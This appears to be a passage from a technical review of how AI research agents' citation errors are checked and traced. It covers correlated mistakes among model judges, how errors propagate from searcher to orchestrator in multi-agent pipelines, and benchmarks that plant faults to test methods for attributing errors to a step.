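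The name Chain-of-Verification usually refers to a procedure in which a model writes checking questions about a draft and answers them separately. In a test on 270 references that experts had judged, a method with this name caught 60 of the 62 bad references and wrongly flagged about 3 of the 208 good ones. The share of bad references fell from 23% before the check to about 1% among those that passed.

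Yesil Science reports that 77% of the errors were PubMed numbers that led to a completely different article, although it describes the typical error as a real paper cited for a claim it doesn't contain. A checker can find a wrong number by comparing the reference with the record under that number, which is much easier than judging whether an article supports a claim. The 97% catch rate is for that easier task, so it is little evidence of how well the check detects unsupported claims.

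*Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* has the same limit. It found that 49% of the model's references to orthopaedic research were correct in every detail, but nobody checked whether the cited studies were relevant to the recommendations. The paper therefore treats 49% as an upper bound on the share of citations that are reliable.

### Checks that share a weakness

A second checker helps only to the extent that it catches errors the first one misses. Suppose 35 of 100 answers are wrong, and each checker catches 60% of the wrong answers and wrongly blocks 10% of the right ones. With one checker, about 19% of the released answers are wrong. If answers must pass two checkers whose mistakes are independent, an average of 5.6 wrong answers get through, and the error rate among released answers falls to about 10%. If both checkers make exactly the same mistakes, the rate stays at 19%.

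Different models can share mistakes. Ding and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 label the same 160 items. The two models agreed closely with each other (a kappa of 0.83) but much less with the human labels (about 0.47). On answers from one set of search engines, the kappa between the models rose to 0.90, but they still diverged from the human labels. Some of the human labels may be wrong, so the models could be right in some of these cases. Their agreement can't establish that, because a shared tendency, such as accepting matching keywords, would also produce agreement.

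Taking a vote has the same problem. Leung, Lumer and colleagues suggest reducing noise by combining judges that disagree. Goo and colleagues object that a majority still has no link to the truth. Voting cancels random mistakes but preserves any mistake that most of the judges make. Finding out which kind is more common requires labels from outside the group.

Using the same model to write and check an answer is the extreme case. If the model learned in training that the coup happened in 1960, it may well accept that date when it reviews the draft. Giving the checker document 4 helps, because the check no longer depends on memory alone.

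A shared search index causes a similar problem for outside checks. If the index holds a false report and three copies of it, a second search may return a copy, which looks like confirmation. If the index lacks the accurate account, neither search can find it. Searching a separate database or tracing both reports to their origin can avoid this problem, but using a different model to search the same index can't.

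### Whether people open the sources

Human readers could provide the independent check, but there is little evidence that they do. In the survey Reeves reported, only one in four ChatGPT users said they click through to links. That figure is self-reported, and users who open a page may not find the relevant passage and compare it with the claim.

Researchers quoted in CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* conclude that checking references isn't a standard part of peer review. According to the article, systematic reviews have found errors in about one in four references in medical journal articles. Some of these errors may be as small as a wrong page number, but a reviewer who looked up each reference would have found many of them.

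One reason checks miss errors is that checking takes a long time. The experts in Hwang and colleagues' study took 45 to 50 minutes to read and rank three reports. When they also had to check five to eight claims in each report and grade its relevance and coverage, they took about 90 minutes. The extra time comes to roughly two or three minutes per claim, even though the experts were given the evidence excerpts. At that rate, checking 200 claims would take most of a working day or longer.

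Finding an error also achieves little if nobody acts on it. The Decoder reports that when Topaz and colleagues audited PubMed Central papers, publishers had not responded to 98.4% of the papers with invented references.

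## Tracing an error to the step that caused it

When an agent searches in rounds, a wrong answer often appears well after the step that caused it. Take a question from the MuSiQue dataset, which asks for the president of the new country that set up a Commission on Truth and Friendship with the country where Satyo Husodo was born. Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026), in *When Failures Propagate*, describe an agent that answers it in three hops:

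1. It searches for Husodo's birth country and finds Indonesia.
2. It searches for Indonesia's commission and finds East Timor.
3. It searches for East Timor's president and finds Francisco Guterres, who is the dataset's answer, although he left office in 2022.

Suppose the search at hop 1 returns a page that lists Husodo's birthplace as Malaysia. The agent then looks for a Malaysian commission, probably finds nothing, and answers that it couldn't identify the president. Someone reading the run backwards would notice the failed search at hop 2, but the page from hop 1 caused that failure.

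The run could also recover. The commission has a distinctive name, so the search at hop 2 might find the page about East Timor anyway. The agent would then give the right answer despite having a wrong birthplace in its notes. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* reports errors in 36.9% of successful runs.

When a run doesn't recover from an error, the agent rarely detects it. In *SearchAuditor*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied 1,243 failed runs and marked the earliest decision in each that, if corrected, would have made the right answer reachable. The agents made an average of 16.7 more tool calls after that decision.

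### Testing each agent against its own inputs

Hirsch and colleagues traced errors through three open-source deep research systems. In one of them, Nvidia AI-Q, searchers fetch and condense web pages, researchers write notes with citations, and an orchestrator directs the work and writes the report.

Comparing the report with its cited pages shows which sentences lack support, but not which agent is responsible. Hirsch and colleagues therefore compare each agent's sentences only with the input that agent received. They assume this input is correct, so an agent passes the check if it accurately repeats something another agent made up.

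A model judge applies up to four tests to a sentence and stops at the first one the sentence fails. Suppose the orchestrator has three notes for the Kinshasa question. The first, that Kinshasa is the capital, cites document 2. The second, that there was a coup there on 28 March 2004, cites document 4. The third, that the coup's leaders fled abroad, has no citation.

| Error type | The sentence fails if | Example |
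| --- | --- | --- |
| Hallucination | the inputs don't fully support it | "The coup took place on 23 March 2004", citing document 4 |
| Reliance on uncited input | the inputs with citations don't support it by themselves | "The leaders fled abroad", citing document 4 |
| Uncited output | it has no citation | "A coup took place in the capital on 28 March 2004", citing nothing |
| Insufficient citations | it leaves out a citation that its support depends on | The same sentence, citing only document 4 |

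A hallucination here is a statement that the agent's own inputs don't support, so it can still be true. For example, the judge flagged a sentence about Japanese consumers paying more for safe food, although some of the points that the inputs didn't support were on the cited page. They may have come from the orchestrator's training.

To trace an error, the judge starts with a report sentence that its citations don't support and tests whether the orchestrator introduced the error. If it did, the trace ends there. If not, the judge follows the supporting passages to the agents that wrote them and tests those agents the same way, until it finds an error or reaches a web page.

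One AI-Q report said that the US Space Force planned to put its tracking data into shared databases. The orchestrator took this claim from a researcher agent's note, and the researcher took it from a summary written by the search service. None of the pages the service summarized mentioned such a plan, so the error began in the summary. Both agents repeated the claim accurately, and the report cited real articles for it.

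An error can also become harder to recognise as it moves through the pipeline. In another run, a researcher invented a procedure for scheduling capacity on Google's cloud service, including commands. The orchestrator reduced it to general advice about schedules, which looks much less suspicious. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) reports a similar effect in an experiment with 346 planted hallucinations. At least 81 were detectable early in the pipeline but not at its final stage.

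### Why the report writer gets most of the blame

Hirsch and colleagues measured how often each agent made errors in a sample of everything it wrote, and separately traced the errors that reached the final reports. Both sets of figures come from 20 research queries.

| System and agent | Sampled sentences with an error | Share of final-report errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI-Q orchestrator | 30.9% | 84.7% |
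| AI-Q researcher | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| AI-Q searcher (summaries) | 62.0% | 0.4% |
| MS-Agent orchestrator | 16.8% | 52.6% |
| MS-Agent reporter, which drafts chapters | 61.6% | 47.4% |
| TrajectoryKit orchestrator | 92.5% | 100% |

AI-Q's researcher made errors more than twice as often as its orchestrator, but 200 of the 236 errors in the reports were attributed to the orchestrator. One reason is that much of what a researcher writes never reaches the report.

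The trace tests the orchestrator first and stops at the first error, so a sentence that both agents got wrong counts only against the orchestrator. If a researcher invents a figure and the orchestrator repeats it without a citation, the label is "uncited output" and nobody examines the invention. The researcher's 14.8% is therefore probably too low.

AI-Q's orchestrator runs on GPT-5.2, while its researcher agents run on the much smaller Nemotron Nano 30B, so the researcher agents' high error rate may be due more to the model than to the role. Hirsch and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate the two effects.

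About 70% of the AI-Q orchestrator's errors were citation errors, and the rest were hallucinations. Hirsch and colleagues tried two repairs on 50 queries. One replaced the researchers' notes with raw snippets from the pages they cited, because only 3.8% of the snippets had errors. The other added a sentence to the orchestrator's prompt telling it not to use information without citations.

| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision |
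| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% |
| Snippets instead of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% |
| Added instruction | 69.6% | 91.0% |

Report quality hardly changed. The standard errors for recall are 3 to 4 points, so chance could explain part of the 5-point gains.

The change in error types is better evidence that the instruction had an effect. Uncited output fell from 48% to 13% of the orchestrator's errors. But citation errors as a whole fell only from 70% to 60%, so the other two types of citation error must have grown from about 22% to 47%. Many sentences apparently gained a citation that did not fully support them.

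The automated verdicts matched human labels on 76% of 50 AI-Q sentences, with a kappa of 0.62. Two human annotators agreed with each other somewhat better, with a kappa of 0.71. Tracing an error to a researcher requires a correct verdict on the orchestrator and then another on the researcher. If each verdict had an independent 76% chance of being right, both would be right 58% of the time, so a trace becomes less reliable the further back it goes.

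### Planting an error and letting the agent continue

Nobody knows for certain where the errors in those reports began. Pothuru and colleagues get around this by planting the errors themselves. Their benchmark, AgenticRAG-FP, works in four steps:

1. An agent answers a multi-hop question.
2. A program alters one hop and records which one.
3. The agent continues from that hop with new queries and new documents.
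4. If the final answer is wrong, a diagnostic method has to name the altered hop.

Letting the agent continue is essential because editing a saved run would leave the later hops unchanged, so it couldn't show whether the agent would repair the error.

The program plants two kinds of fault. A structural fault removes the retrieved evidence, replaces it with irrelevant documents, or adds a false or outdated claim. A content fault changes one fact in an otherwise relevant document.

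Claude Haiku 4.5 usually recovered from a structural fault, still answering 82% to 84% of three-hop MuSiQue questions correctly. For changed facts, which the researchers also tested on GPT-4o-mini, the recovery rate was about 70% at hops 1 and 2 but only 27% at hop 3, where the agent has fewer chances to search again. The benchmark counts any right answer, so some of these recoveries may have come from parametric memory.

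When a fact was changed, the false value seldom appeared in the agent's later queries or final answer. Of 527 final answers, 60 repeated the false value and 117 were wrong in some other way. When the agent searched again, the false value appeared in a later query only 6% of the time. In the question about Husodo, the program replaced "East Timor" with "Chris Harrison" at hop 2. The agent continued for three rounds without using that name in a query, then answered that the documents didn't name the president.

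Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, also found few visible links of this kind. In five deep research agents, only 0.2% to 1.8% of planned actions were based on an earlier hallucinated claim. But one such action can ruin a run if every later step depends on its result.

### A rule that always blames the first hop

Pothuru and colleagues tested three diagnostic methods on the structural faults that led to wrong answers. They also scored a rule that always names hop 1. The last column pools all 100 failures.

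| Method | Fault at hop 1 (43 failures) | Hop 2 (36) | Hop 3 (21) | All 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always name hop 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 43% |
| Answer coverage | 91% | 0% | 0% | 39% |
| Repair of a single hop | 51% | 25% | 48% | 41% |
| Model judge | 26% | 25% | 43% | 29% |

The coverage method, adapted from Jiao and colleagues' Doctor-RAG, checks each hop's evidence for the words of the correct final answer and selects the earliest hop where too few of them appear. Hop 1 of a three-hop question usually fails this test even when nothing is wrong with it, because its evidence doesn't need to contain the final answer. For example, a page about Husodo's birthplace doesn't need to mention East Timor's president. The method selected hop 1 in 96% of the failures.

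Its 91% at hop 1 is therefore no evidence that it can diagnose errors. In the pooled column, the rule that uses no input beats every method only because 43 of the failures began at hop 1. No method exceeded 48% at hops 2 and 3. Guessing among three hops would be right about 33% of the time, so the 25% scores at hop 2 are no better than guessing.

On other benchmarks, the best position to guess is different. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found that always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time in the failures they tested, mostly because of how people had defined the labels. In *ReCast* (2026), always naming the first step was right only 2% to 16% of the time. Naagarajan and Streif recommend reporting how far a method beats the best rule of this kind. By that measure, single-hop repair would score −2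 points on the 100 pooled failures, and the model judge −14.

### Two ways to test a repair

Single-hop repair is the substitution test applied to one hop at a time. It reruns the hop's original query on clean documents, leaves every other hop unchanged, and has the model answer again. Pothuru and colleagues also tried a version in which the agent starts again from the repaired hop. Both versions start at hop 1 and stop at the first repair that produces the right answer.

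The results for changed facts were as follows:

| Method | Fact changed at hop 1 (91 failures) | Hop 2 (51) | Hop 3 (35) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer coverage | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Model judge | 43% | 49% | 57% |
| Repair of a single hop | 88% | 59% | Not tested |
| Repair, then continue afresh | 92% | 14% | Not tested |

The repair methods could try only two hops in this experiment, so they never reached hop 3.

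The fall from 92% to 14% probably occurs because the method repairs hop 1 first, even when the false fact is at hop 2. The agent then redoes hop 2 with clean documents, which removes the false fact and corrects the answer, so the method attributes the error to hop 1. In the Chris Harrison case, this method did attribute the error to hop 1, while the model judge attributed it to hop 3. Only single-hop repair correctly identified hop 2.

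Single-hop repair has the opposite weakness. If an early error led to bad searches later, correcting only the early hop keeps their results, and the answer may stay wrong.

Single-hop repair made 30 correct diagnoses out of 51 (59%) and the judge made 25 (49%), a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.33). Other samples are smaller, and the 21 structural failures at hop 3 came from only 10 questions. Pothuru and colleagues haven't yet measured how often the agent fails when they restart it without planting a fault, so some of the failures may not be caused by the planted fault.

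The judge, the coverage method and both repair methods also received the reference answer, which the repair methods rely on to decide when to stop. That is reasonable for debugging on a test set, but a live system doesn't have a reference answer.

### Where support ended and where the cause was planted

Hirsch and colleagues look for the agent that wrote something its inputs didn't support, while the target in AgenticRAG-FP is the hop where someone planted a fault. The two approaches can give different results for the same run.

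In the Chris Harrison case, the altered document contains the false name. An agent that repeated the name and cited the document would pass every test in Hirsch and colleagues' method, which would trace the claim to the document and assign no fault. AgenticRAG-FP, by contrast, puts the cause at hop 2.

Suppose the program removes the evidence at hop 1 and the agent guesses that Husodo was born in Malaysia. Hirsch and colleagues' method would attribute the error to the agent's guess, while the benchmark's label is the missing search result. Both are defensible, because either restoring the evidence or declining to guess would have prevented the error. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also notes that several steps in one failed run can meet its definition of the decisive step.

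Some failures have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failed customer-service runs and could confirm a decisive step in only 66. In most of the others, the agent stopped while it could still have reached the goal.

Tracing support is more practical for long cited reports, because it needs neither a correct answer nor a second run. Planting faults is better for testing a diagnostic method, because the cause is known. But planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2026), in *From Logs to Faults*, gave two coding agents the logs of simpler systems that search once per question, and asked them to identify the faulty stages:

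| Diagnostic tool | Faulty stages found, runs with planted faults | Faulty stages found, ordinary runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | 69% | 46% |
| Codex | 74% | 40% |
| RAGLog | 86% | 78% |

RAGLog is Naveed and colleagues' own tool. They trained it on labelled runs, and it needs no reference answers. Many of the planted faults were altered queries, which are fairly easy to spot in a log, so part of the gap is due to the choice of faults.

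Longer search runs are harder to diagnose. The best method that Liang and colleagues tested identified the exact step that caused the error in 44.9% of the failed runs. Its input indicated that every run had failed but didn't include the correct answers.

Identifying the step that caused an error also isn't enough to fix the run. Liang and colleagues took 213 failed runs by the model Kimi-K2.6 and restarted each from the step their method had identified. With specific instructions about what to change, the agent corrected 17.4% of them. With only a general hint to reconsider, it corrected 5.6%, fewer than the 9.4% it corrected when it started again from the original question. The context of a resumed run still contains the material that misled the agent, so a fresh start can work better unless the agent is also told what went wrong.
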